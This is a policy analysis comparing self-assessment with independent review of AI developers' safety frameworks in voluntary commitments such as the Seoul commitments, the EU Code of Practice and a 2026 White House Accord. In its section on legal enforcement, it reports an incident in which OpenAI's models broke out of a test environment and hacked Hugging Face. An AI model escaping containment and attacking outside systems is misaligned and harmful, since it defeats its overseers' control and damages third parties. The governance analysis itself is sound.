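# Self-assessment or independent review first in voluntary AI safety commitments

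## What companies sign, and the ways of checking it

Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI models have signed a series of voluntary safety commitments, usually at a government's invitation. They promise, among other things, to test their models for severe risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Under some commitments, they also promise to publish a safety framework, which is a policy on how the developer will identify, measure and limit such risks from its most capable models. Sign-up is when a developer publicly joins a commitment and may call itself a signatory.

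A developer's signature doesn't show whether its framework is any good, so someone has to judge the framework. The developer can judge it and then sign. Outside experts can judge it first, so that only developers who pass can sign. Or the developer can sign on its own judgement and face an outside review by a fixed date. The choice matters because customers, rival developers and governments draw conclusions from the list of signatories, and what they can reasonably conclude depends on which arrangement was used.

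### What a safety framework contains

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, calls its safety policy the Preparedness Framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared twelve companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Version 2 of OpenAI's framework is one of six that include all nine elements METR looked for.

OpenAI's framework covers three areas of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area, OpenAI writes a threat model, which describes how a model's abilities could lead to severe harm, and uses it to set two capability thresholds. A model reaches "High" if it could significantly widen an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open a new one with no ready precedent. For biological and chemical weapons, a model is at High if it gives a novice with basic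 technical training meaningful help in making a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is at Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new agent, or if it can carry out the whole engineering process without a human once connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI commits not to deploy a model at the High threshold until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the associated risk, and to have appropriate security controls while it develops the model. At the Critical threshold, the safeguards must also be in place during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release. A developer that can't build the safeguards therefore has to stop. OpenAI's own staff, through an internal Safety Advisory Group, review and approve the threat models from which its thresholds come.

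Other frameworks cover less. All twelve in METR's comparison include deployment safeguards and some form of accountability, but only nine have capability thresholds and only eight have conditions for halting development. The framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code, but barely addresses catastrophes. The mere fact that a company has published a framework therefore reveals fairly little about its commitments.

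### Adequacy and compliance

A reviewer can ask two separate questions about a document like OpenAI's. The first, the subject of an adequacy review, is whether the framework as written would keep risk acceptably low. The reviewer would consider, for example, whether a model just short of the High threshold for biology could already do serious damage, and how much reduction in risk counts as sufficient. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that OpenAI and Meta define acceptable risk relative to what competitors have deployed, so an adequacy reviewer would also want to know how far a reckless competitor could lower the standard.

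A compliance review checks whether a developer follows its framework. For OpenAI, this would include whether it ran the evaluations before releasing a particular model, whether the Safety Advisory Group approved the threat model, and whether the safeguards existed on launch day. A developer can pass this review but fail a review of the framework itself if it follows a weak framework to the letter. The reverse can happen if a developer writes an excellent framework and ignores it.

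In the clause of California's Senate Bill 53 that METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, which makes compliance a legal duty. The clause also requires the developer to describe its approach to thresholds, but lets it choose where to set them.

Homewood and colleagues draw the line slightly differently by including how a company implements its framework in the adequacy review. For questions of timing, implementation is better kept on the compliance side, because it happens after the company has written the framework.

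Compliance reviews also need some design, because a reviewer can't simply check off a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize". Homewood and colleagues describe three approaches. The reviewer can work from the framework's own wording, which takes little effort but leaves a lot to interpretation. The reviewer can instead translate the framework into specific controls and check each one. A control might be that the Safety Advisory Group's written approval predates the launch. Or the reviewer can translate the framework into processes and assess whether each has reached a target level of maturity.

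The date of sign-up matters so much because the two reviews need different evidence. A review of adequacy relies mainly on the framework itself, which exists as soon as the developer has written it, while a review of compliance relies on evidence of the developer's conduct. Homewood and colleagues sort the possible sources into structural information, such as organisation charts; procedural information, such as internal reports and system documentation; operational information, including staff interviews about how the procedures run in practice; and technical information from monitoring systems and code. On the day a developer adopts a framework and signs, a reviewer could inspect the charts and perhaps some of the documentation. But no model has yet gone through the process, and nobody has had to choose between keeping a launch date and delaying to add a missing safeguard. Outsiders probably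 most want to know about that choice, which may be years away.

At sign-up, a reviewer can judge adequacy in full but compliance only in part, if at all. A partial judgment is possible when the developer had a framework before signing. OpenAI, for example, adopted its first Preparedness Framework in 2023, the year before it joined the Seoul commitments, so a reviewer could have looked at several months of behaviour under it. A reviewer could also forecast compliance, which is useful but much weaker than a finding. According to Homewood and colleagues, the third draft of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they *will* adhere to their frameworks.

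"In full" also needs qualifying. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the text of the earliest of these commitments, describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and two competent reviewers could disagree about the same framework, though they would at least both have the document. Their verdict would also apply to only one version. All twelve frameworks in METR's comparison provide for updates, so a judgement of adequacy at sign-up may no longer hold once the developer revises the text.

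### Three orders

Self-assessment is the developer's own judgement that its framework or conduct meets the commitment. In the simplest arrangement, the company reads the commitment, decides that it qualifies or soon will, and signs without any outside review. An outsider who sees the word "signatory" then knows that the company has made a public promise, which is somewhat useful because employees, journalists and rivals can hold the company to it later. But the outsider learns nothing about the framework's quality except that the developer approves of it, because careful and careless developers get the same label.

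Under review before sign-up, a developer can sign only after independent reviewers, meaning people outside the company with no stake in the result, accept its framework. The developer would write the framework, give it to the reviewers with any confidential material they need, and perhaps revise it after objections. The reviewer could be a single firm. For compliance reviews, Homewood and colleagues consider candidates including the Big Four accounting firms, law firms, and evaluation organisations such as METR. The reviewer could also be a standing panel of outside experts that judges several developers against the same criteria, so their results would be comparable.

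When independent review comes first, "signatory" means that outsiders read a particular version of the company's framework and found it adequate. It does not mean that the company follows the framework, though many readers would surely assume so. A company's absence from the list also becomes harder to interpret, because the company may have failed the review, be waiting for it, or never have applied, and outsiders cannot tell which unless the reviewers publish their refusals.

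The remaining order is staged review, in which the developer signs on its own assessment and an independent review follows by a stated date. Before that date, an outsider learns from the label "signatory" what they would under self-assessment, plus that the company has agreed to an outside check. After it, they can learn more than they would from review before sign-up, because the developer has some months of conduct to examine and the reviewers can assess adequacy and early compliance together.

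A staged commitment depends heavily on what happens to a company that fails the review or misses the date. If the company stays on the list regardless, the label again means only that the company assessed itself, and few outsiders will notice. For a developer whose compliance review goes badly, Homewood and colleagues consider consequences ranging from no delay, through a delay to certain development or deployment steps until the company complies in key areas, to a delay until it complies in every area. A staged commitment would need a rule like this, and also a rule for whether the company stays on the list.

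Either kind of outside review would need repeating because developers revise their frameworks so often. Homewood and colleagues suggest an ad hoc compliance review in their minimal package and a review every twelve months in their two more demanding packages.

### The terms of four commitments

Most of the record comes from four sets of commitments. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made the first set at the White House in July 2023, according to the fact sheet archived in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Fifteen companies had joined by the end of that year, and the White House (2024) announced Apple as the sixteenth. In May 2024, sixteen companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, and METR counts four that joined later. The EU's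 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice followed in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

| Commitment | Due at signing | Due later | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
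| White House, 2023 | Eight commitments, effective immediately; no safety framework | Outside and internal testing, and a public report, for major new models | No one has the task |
| Seoul, 2024 | Agreement to the terms; no finished framework | A published safety framework by the summit in France in early 2025 | No one has the task; companies explain any outside involvement |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | A form with the signature of someone who can bind the company | Full implementation, with fines from August 2026 | The European Commission, through its AI Office |
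| White House Accord, 2026 | Agreement to four layers of controls and audits | Assessments by an external auditor or evaluator | That auditor or evaluator, an internal team and a board committee |

The 2023 text is mostly a list of practices. Companies commit to red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) by their own staff and outsiders, and to sharing information about risks with each other and with governments. They commit to protecting unreleased model weights, the learned parameters a thief would need to run the model. They also promise rewards for people who report flaws, ways to identify AI-generated audio and images, public reports on what each significant new model can and can't do, research on societal risks, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. Commitments that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the frontier of the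 time, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. The companies intend the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues comes into force.

That list does not include a safety framework, so reviewers in 2023 would have had no document to assess for adequacy. It mentions independent experts only as testers of models. It was left to each company to say whether it had run the tests and published the reports.

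At Seoul, the framework became the centre of the commitment. Under AGORA's text of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a signatory will assess risks before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training. It will set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, with input from its home government "as appropriate", and explain how it chose them. It will describe its safeguards and what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. In the extreme case, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. It will also assign responsibility and resources internally, and be open about implementation unless this would increase risk or disclose sensitive commercial information out of proportion to the benefit.

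Companies were to demonstrate all this by publishing the framework. If a company had no framework when it signed, nobody could yet review even whether it was adequate. The deadline makes Seoul look a little like a staged commitment, but it required companies only to publish a document, not to have it reviewed. The UK government did organise a conference in San Francisco that November, where developers were to set out details of their frameworks in workshops and discussions.

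The final item in the Seoul text comes closest to a provision for review. Signatories will explain "how, if at all" external actors take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework and their adherence to it. The item lists adequacy and adherence separately and makes outside involvement in either optional, so a company could satisfy it by explaining that it involves nobody. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Ben Garfinkel, director of the Centre for the Governance of AI, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. A year later he co-authored the Homewood and colleagues paper, which starts from the observation that it is often still unclear whether companies adhere to their frameworks.

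The EU Code differs in kind because companies sign it to show compliance with a law, the EU's AI Act. The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate tool for that purpose. They assessed only the Code itself, so an outsider cannot learn anything from their confirmation about an individual signatory's framework.

The Accord of 2026 explicitly provides for an outside assessor. Under the clause reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor or evaluator assesses whether controls, monitoring and detection "are operating as intended". That is close to a compliance review, because the clause doesn't include judging whether the intended controls would be enough. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reported that there is no common government-appointed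 auditor or single testing method, which suggests that each company will choose its own.

None of the four commitments required an outsider to approve a company's framework before the company signed. The nearest thing in American policy is an executive order of June 2026 that, according to PPC Land (2026), created a voluntary review of certain frontier models before release. That is a review of a model before launch rather than of a framework before signing. Some developers have gone further on their own. By 2025 Anthropic and G42, a developer in the United Arab Emirates, had each committed to commissioning third-party reviews of their compliance with their own frameworks. These reviews happen after a framework is adopted, and the company hires the reviewer.

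## The case for self-assessment at sign-up

Developers joined all four sets of commitments on their own judgement. Defenders of this arrangement argue that, while the field is so young, the drawbacks of an outside test before sign-up would outweigh the benefits. They mostly don't claim that developers are good judges of themselves. Wildeford, a forecaster and AI policy writer, presents much of this case in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, written from the Paris summit of February 2025. He thinks binding rules will eventually have to follow.

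### Who an entry test would keep out

Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and G42 all signed in Seoul in May 2024 but published their frameworks only around the Paris summit, nine months later. If a panel had admitted only developers with an acceptable framework, these companies would have had nothing to show it. They could not have signed, and would have had neither a commitment to write a framework nor a deadline for writing one.

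A developer with a poor framework is the harder case. Having a panel reject it would keep a weak framework off the list of signatories, but the company would go on training models without having promised anything. Letting it sign on its own assessment would at least give its critics what Wildeford calls "a basis to see where companies are at and push for more". Because careless developers are the most likely to fail an entry test, the test would exclude the companies whose promises outsiders most want.

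However, a company can drop a voluntary promise whenever it likes. Wildeford cites Google, which announced in 2018, after staff protests over a military project, that it would not develop AI for weapons or surveillance. It removed that commitment in 2025, citing competition and geopolitics. One of Wildeford's readers added that unchecked pledges might do harm by giving people a false sense of safety. Wildeford responds that a public promise puts a company's reputation at stake, and that backsliding can bring public outrage and government action. He concedes that this works only if governments and the public are paying attention. The Google case gives some support to both sides, since making the promise public let everyone see the reversal but did not prevent it.

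Wildeford describes competition between developers as a prisoner's dilemma in which all would be better off if all were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others are careful. A developer will stay careful only if it believes that its rivals are doing the same, and unchecked signatures give it little reason to believe so, even if every developer signs.

Allowing self-assessment at sign-up does not guarantee that many developers will join. Only six companies signed the Accord of 2026. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly welcomes the Accord, asks what would happen if a new frontier developer emerged and declined to follow it. The participation argument also depends on the assumption that a refused developer would give up, but it might instead fix its framework and apply again. There have been no refusals so far to show which is more likely.

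### When breaking a promise is illegal

The participation argument is much stronger if a signature has legal consequences, as it may in the United States. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A company doesn't have to say anything about its safety work, but if it does, the statement must not mislead.

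If a developer announced that an outside auditor checks its safety controls every year, and no auditor ever came, the FTC could treat the claim as deceptive. It would have to show that the company made the claim, that the claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and that it mattered to their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The agency could then settle or litigate for an order requiring the company to do what it had promised, and violating that order could bring civil penalties. The FTC has long taken this approach to broken privacy policies, which companies also write themselves.

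The Cato Institute says that public commitments could let the FTC "step in and punish the labs" that break them, which would make a nominally voluntary document partly enforceable. This enforcement would not need a panel at sign-up, which helps the case for self-assessment. But Cato notes that the Accord leaves open which agency or document would settle whether a company's controls are "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what the sanctions would be. It worries that this vagueness gives the executive too much latitude to punish companies it dislikes.

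The vagueness could just as easily protect the companies. Proving that controls weren't robust is much harder than proving that an auditor never came. It would also be hard to show that a clause about biological weapons affected anyone's decision to buy a chatbot subscription. Deception law also gives a developer whose lawyers expect to see its framework in court a reason to write "as appropriate" wherever it can. An adequacy review would catch such wording.

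The enforcement record doesn't yet settle whether the theory works. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was looking into allegations of unfair or deceptive acts by AI companies, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). That was the day after the companies signed the Accord, but Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the inquiry had been under way for months, so it can't have begun as a way of enforcing the Accord. In October the agency subpoenaed both companies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, some marketing materials, and content about privacy policies, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.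 The marketing materials could conceivably include a safety framework, but Engadget mentions neither frameworks nor voluntary commitments.

California's lawsuit comes closer. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the state claims that OpenAI's conduct was a public nuisance and that it violated the state's Unfair Competition Law. The nuisance claim would not require OpenAI to have made any promise. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unfair" or "fraudulent" practices, in the words of the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

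Public assurances clearly matter to the second claim. Attorney General Rob Bonta calls OpenAI's promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). His office says OpenAI told the public it ran its experimental tests under strict controls and constant oversight, The Vanguard USA reports. But neither account mentions the Preparedness Framework, the Seoul commitments or the Accord as the source of a broken promise. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major developer has identified, and no court has yet tested the allegations. If California wins on this claim, the same reasoning would presumably apply to a published framework that makes equally definite statements.

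California also obtained a firmer promise from OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico, says Bonta cleared the company's restructuring in 2025 under a binding agreement that required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. The state can enforce such an agreement without arguing about what customers believed.

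Florida had already sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* says the company falsely assured users that its product was safe. The state seeks penalties of up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The suit is mostly about harm to ordinary ChatGPT users, including self-harm, rather than the severe risks that safety frameworks address.

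Wildeford points to negligence as a second legal route. When a court decides whether a company took reasonable care, it often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers promise to test for dangerous capabilities and then do so, a developer that skips the tests is easier to sue, even if it never signed anything. This partly answers Cato's question about newcomers, though Cato notes that courts would need time to adopt such a standard. But if the common practice is a set of weak frameworks that developers approved for themselves, a court may accept those as the standard of reasonable care.

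### Fixing the criteria too early

A panel needs criteria, and many people who test AI models professionally say nobody knows the right ones yet. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said the results get noisier as testers move from single models to systems of several interacting agents.

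Wildeford argues that rules written before an issue is understood can block good things and be hard to undo. He cites American environmental reviews, which can take more than four or five years and delay the clean energy projects they should favour. He would rather let companies try practices voluntarily, then put the ones that work into law. Aviation developed roughly this way, with airlines adopting standards through industry associations before regulators formalised them. The Cato Institute likes the Accord for a similar reason, and approves of letting companies choose an auditor who has no government licence.

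Assessors' own views have changed quickly enough to make the worry concrete. In October 2024, METR and the research organisation RAND won funding for a joint project that would include evaluating each new generation of models before release (RAND, 2024). Three months later, METR argued that pre-deployment testing is not an adequate framework for managing AI risk, because models can be dangerous before anyone releases them. By July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, was saying in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that external deployment is "no longer the important barrier for harm". The Hugging Face attack that month came from models under test. A panel that had based its criteria on pre-release checks in 2024 would have been checking at the wrong time.

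This example is not fully convincing, because the Seoul text already covered risks during training, and a competent panel could have seen the point at the time. Much of an adequacy review also doesn't depend on evaluation science. Some published frameworks have no capability thresholds, and a reviewer can notice that without knowing where the thresholds should be. Immature science is a problem for self-assessment too, since a developer's own tests have the same faults and the developer has an incentive to interpret the results favorably.

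Defenders of self-assessment can reply that a panel's bad criterion would affect everyone who wants to sign, not just one developer. That seems right, and it is a good reason for a panel to avoid dictating exact thresholds, but a much weaker reason to have no outside check on the basics. Wildeford himself doubts that AI leaves enough time for the aviation route. Pennsylvania passed its first dam safety law after a dam collapse killed 78 people in 1911, but a large enough AI disaster might leave no one alive to pass a law afterward.

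### Weeks to sign, months to review

Political openings can be brief. In September 2026 President Trump called warnings about the dangers of AI a "HOAX", and later that month he hosted the signing of the Accord, as ABC News reported. Requiring an outside review first would have delayed the signing, and the president might not have stayed interested.

Requiring independent review first would probably have delayed sign-up by months. OpenAI announced its first agreements with outside assessors under the new arrangements in mid-November, about seven weeks after the signing, and those were agreements to begin work. METR's reviews of Anthropic's periodic reports on the risks from its models also suggest that review takes roughly months rather than weeks. METR posted its review of one section of the February 2026 report on 8 May, and its reviews of two sections of the August report on 20 October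 and 5 November. These reviews cover risk reports rather than frameworks, and METR may have finished some of the work before posting it.

A quick signature is useful only if the developer acts on it. The Seoul signatories got their publicity nine months before their frameworks were due. OpenAI did follow up with new assessor agreements, which it said support its commitments under the Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It is hard to say how much the Accord contributed, because OpenAI was also under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face attack and had already promised to bring in outside evaluators. Speed is a decent reason to let developers sign first, but it doesn't justify having no checks afterwards.

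### Who would do the reviewing

In a 2024 online discussion, a critic suggested that Anthropic could have a strong third party audit its safety framework. An Anthropic employee answered that he wasn't aware of any third party that could currently do it. He said the company had promised to seek feedback from outside experts and was funding new evaluators, but for the moment an audit seemed to him "a fabricated option rather than lack of ambition".

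The critic replied that METR was willing to try, and that it had earlier lacked the access for a proper evaluation and had worked under a confidentiality agreement. Someone writing for METR then said it was "somewhat capacity constrained" and couldn't promise thorough evaluations for all the top developers at short notice. But this person said the developers' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise, especially for lighter work such as reviewing a developer's proposed framework and giving feedback. That work is very nearly an adequacy review, the kind of check that could most easily happen before sign-up. So even in 2024, the capacity argument was weakest against that kind of check.

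Both limits have since changed. According to its *November 2025 progress report* (2025), METR was seeking on the order of $5 million for each of its three main lines of work. On 14 August 2026, METR reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. For comparison, the 2024 project with RAND brought the two organisations about $38 million combined.

Evaluators are now shorter of staff than of money. METR had about 35 employees and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said the problem was finding talent. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the rest of the field as a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits, and nobody has settled who should pay them. Some of the testing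 is also expensive. One evaluator told Axios that testing a model's hacking ability responsibly would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in competition with the Russian and North Korean governments.

Outside evaluators now have much better access, at least at the largest developers. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes a study that used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In October Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access close to that of its own risk staff, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report. In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and ITPro reports that they can see unreleased models, source code and monitoring systems where an evaluation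 needs them. However, OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for mishandling sensitive information, and CNBC reports that two of them believed they had instead lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

Some reviewers can now do the work, but six people is about a sixth of METR's reported staff, and they are all at one company. Sending six to each of the twenty Seoul signatories would take 120 people. Deep reviews of every developer are not feasible for now, and requiring one before sign-up would create a long queue. Reading frameworks is more feasible, since METR has already compared twelve of them without a staff of hundreds. A panel would have to protect any confidential material it received, which is a burden for small organisations. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and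 later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

### The developers' own account

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are frontier AI developers, holds that outside assessments "can complement – but do not replace" a company's internal safety processes. It argues that internal teams know their systems best, while outsiders bring independence, specialist knowledge and a fresh perspective. Under the Forum's approach, the developer first assesses a model's capabilities, then assesses the safeguards if the model crosses a threshold. Outsiders can help at either stage.

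An outside assessor can confirm the developer's work, for instance by rerunning the tests on a model that scored just below a dangerous threshold, or by checking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or only textbook knowledge. It can also test the model with its own methods, including deliberate attacks on the safeguards. Or it can provide expertise the developer lacks, which is useful but isn't much of a check.

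The Forum is cautious because few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments, and because there are no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities, which makes different assessors' results hard to compare. A panel's main purpose is to produce comparable results. The Forum also notes that a review of documents shows how a developer intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. This limitation would apply to a review before sign-up, which would consist largely of reading documents.

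The Forum's members are the companies that would be assessed, and its report leaves them in control of the process. Developers "may" engage assessors, at the times and depths the developers think most informative. For some tests, the Forum would accept internal staff as assessors if they are independent enough of the teams whose work they examine. The report covers assessments of models and safeguards and says little about whether outsiders should judge a framework before a company adopts it, so it isn't really an argument against such a review.

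Some of what the Forum says supports independent review instead, because it describes mistakes that competent internal teams made and did not catch. According to the Forum, outsiders who rerun a developer's tests often find subtle but important problems, such as errors in how the developer ran the test, unnoticed biases in the scoring method, or results that change with small differences in wording.

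## The case for an independent check before sign-up

Outsiders can conclude very little from a list of signatories that any developer can join. This matters more to people who want an independent check first than to defenders of self-assessment, who care most about getting developers to promise something.

Hardly anyone in the AI debate argues specifically for an independent check before sign-up. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) comes close. It proposes that independent experts review a framework "during the initial drafting phase" and at every update, and that governments should ultimately decide whether it is adequate. But it doesn't say that a developer must pass a review before signing a commitment. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) discusses programmes in which an assessment comes before the label, though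 it covers ethics principles rather than safety commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues for regular audits with deep access to confidential information, but a company could sign first and be audited later. The case for a check before sign-up therefore has to draw mainly on the economics of labels.

### When a label is informative

The economist Michael Spence developed the theory of signalling to explain how better-informed people communicate what they know to less informed ones, according to the Nobel Prize's *A. Michael Spence*. His main example was education. An employer can infer from a degree that an applicant is able, even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as able people find degrees easier to get. If universities gave degrees to anyone who asked, employers would learn nothing from them.

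A signature on a voluntary commitment is currently weak evidence that a developer is careful, because a careless developer can sign about as easily. The careless developer runs more legal risk, since it is more likely to break its promise, but that difference is small while nobody has enforced such a promise in court. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) treats stated commitments as only one kind of signal and lists agreeing to allow audits as another. Agreeing to an audit is informative because a developer with something to hide is presumably less willing to do it.

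Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derives the condition exactly. Suppose a share *a* of developers have adequate frameworks. An adequate developer ends up with the label with probability *p*, and an inadequate one with probability *q*. By Bayes' rule, the share of label-holders that are adequate is:

*ap* / (*ap* + (1 − *a*)*q*)

The label is evidence that a developer is adequate only if this share is larger than *a*. Dividing both sides by *a* and rearranging gives (1 − *a*)*p* > (1 − *a*)*q*, which is true exactly when *p* > *q*. So adequate developers must get the label at a higher rate than inadequate ones, no matter how impressive the commitment sounds or how many companies sign it.

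Both probabilities include the decision to apply, so they reflect adverse selection, the tendency of an unchecked label to attract those who most need the credit and least deserve it. A developer with a strong reputation gains little from such a label, while one with a poor reputation gains a lot. If enough strong developers stay away, *q* exceeds *p* and the label becomes evidence against the developer holding it.

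OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all joined the Seoul list, so the problem for now is that strong and weak developers share the same label, not that strong ones avoid it. But Edelman describes how a label can get worse with time if the public judges it by its early members and is slow to update. Good early members give the label a reputation that later, worse members can use.

### An invented example

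This example uses invented numbers. Of 20 developers, 8 have adequate frameworks. If all 20 sign on self-assessment, 40% of signatories are adequate, which is what an outsider would have guessed without the list. A strict panel passes 90% of adequate frameworks and 20% of inadequate ones, while a lenient panel passes 90% and 70%. In the last case, the panel is strict and half of the developers with adequate frameworks refuse to apply. The fractions are averages over many such groups.

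| Arrangement | Signatories | Adequate signatories | Share adequate | Developers left uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 20 | 8 | 40% | 0 |
| Strict panel | 9.6 | 7.2 | 75% | 10.4 |
| Lenient panel | 15.6 | 7.2 | 46% | 4.4 |
| Strict panel, half of adequate developers refuse | 6 | 3.6 | 60% | 14 |

The strict panel nearly doubles the share of adequate signatories. The lenient panel might have to do just as much work, but its list is barely better than one with no check. A government that wanted many signatories at its ceremony would still have a reason to prefer the lenient panel.

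Even if half of the adequate developers refuse review, the strict panel's list is still better than the self-assessed one. The share of listed developers who are adequate would fall back to 40% only if about 78% of adequate developers refused, because an adequate developer would then be no more likely than an inadequate one to hold the label.

The last column shows that the strict panel leaves 10.4 developers uncommitted, 9.6 of them with inadequate frameworks. People who favor self-assessment because it increases participation most want to bind these companies. With refusals, the number uncommitted rises to 14, including 4.4 with adequate frameworks. How much this matters depends on how far an unchecked promise restrains a careless developer.

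### Bargaining power before and after

Defenders of an entry check hope it will improve developers' safety frameworks, which sorting developers does not do by itself. Before sign-up, the panel can ask for changes because the developer wants the label and the panel can withhold it. After sign-up, the panel has to threaten to take the label away, which amounts to publicly accusing a company that may have lawyers and friends in government.

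Website privacy seals show the difference between checking members before sign-up and removing them afterwards. TRUSTe (2006), which sold the seals, said that every site it certified had first had to change something. Edelman cites a count of only two revocations in TRUSTe's first ten years. However, TRUSTe was defending itself against Edelman's criticism, and the changes may have been small.

In the invented example, suppose the strict panel explains its reasons, and half of the 9.6 rejected developers with inadequate frameworks repair them and reapply. The panel passes 90% of the repaired frameworks. The list grows to 13.9 developers, of which 83% are adequate, and the industry now has 12.8 adequate frameworks instead of 8. This would be a much better result than if the panel only sorted adequate frameworks from inadequate ones.

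The panel has this power only if developers want the label. Cihon and colleagues advise that failing an assessment should significantly damage an applicant's reputation or market power, so that applicants take the criteria seriously. They also warn that an onerous assessment may keep good applicants away. These two pieces of advice conflict in a voluntary scheme, because a developer that fears the damage from failing can choose not to apply. Governments could counter this by making the label more valuable. Brundage and colleagues want public procurement to require audits, and a government could also give preference to signatories when it buys AI services.

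### The grading rubric

A panel would need a way to tell adequate frameworks from inadequate ones. The rubric by Alaga and colleagues has seven criteria and 21 indicators, grouped into three categories.

| Category | Criterion | Indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | Causal pathways; empirical evidence; expert opinion |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | Safety margins; redundancies; stress testing; revisions |
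| Adherence | Feasibility | Difficulty of the commitments; competence; resources |
| Adherence | Compliance | Ownership; incentives; monitoring; oversight |
| Adherence | Empowerment | Access to resources; autonomy |
| Assurance | Transparency | Clarity; comprehensiveness; rationales |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | Expert review; implementation audits |

An adequacy review judges a framework's effectiveness. To assess credibility, graders look for reasoning that leads from the threats a developer describes, through its tests and thresholds, to the conclusion that risk stays acceptable. They then ask whether experiments or case studies support that reasoning, and whether experts find it believable. Expert agreement counts as weaker evidence under the rubric because experts can share a bias. To assess robustness, graders ask what happens if part of the framework is wrong. A developer could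 leave a safety margin, for example, by adding safeguards before its model reaches the threshold that requires them.

Grading a company on the adherence criteria amounts to forecasting whether it will comply. Graders ask whether the science needed to keep a promise exists yet, whether the company has enough skilled staff and money, and who is responsible for the work. They also ask whether the people who oversee the framework are separate from those who carry it out, and whether the product team can overrule them. Some of this is hard to see in a published document.

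The rubric's assurance criteria cover whether outsiders can understand and check the commitments. To meet the demanding standard for comprehensiveness, a framework must be described well enough that a third party could implement it independently. The criteria also include expert reviews and regular audits of implementation.

Graders give each criterion one of six grades:

| Grade | How far the framework satisfies the criterion | Effort compared with the stakes |
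|---|---|---|
| A | Fully; further improvement would be marginal | Clearly commensurate |
| B | Mostly; minor areas for improvement | Appears commensurate |
| C | Core aspects; notable areas for improvement | Just short of commensurate |
| D | Partially; major areas for improvement | Not commensurate |
| E | Minimally; weaknesses put overall quality in doubt | Clearly not commensurate |
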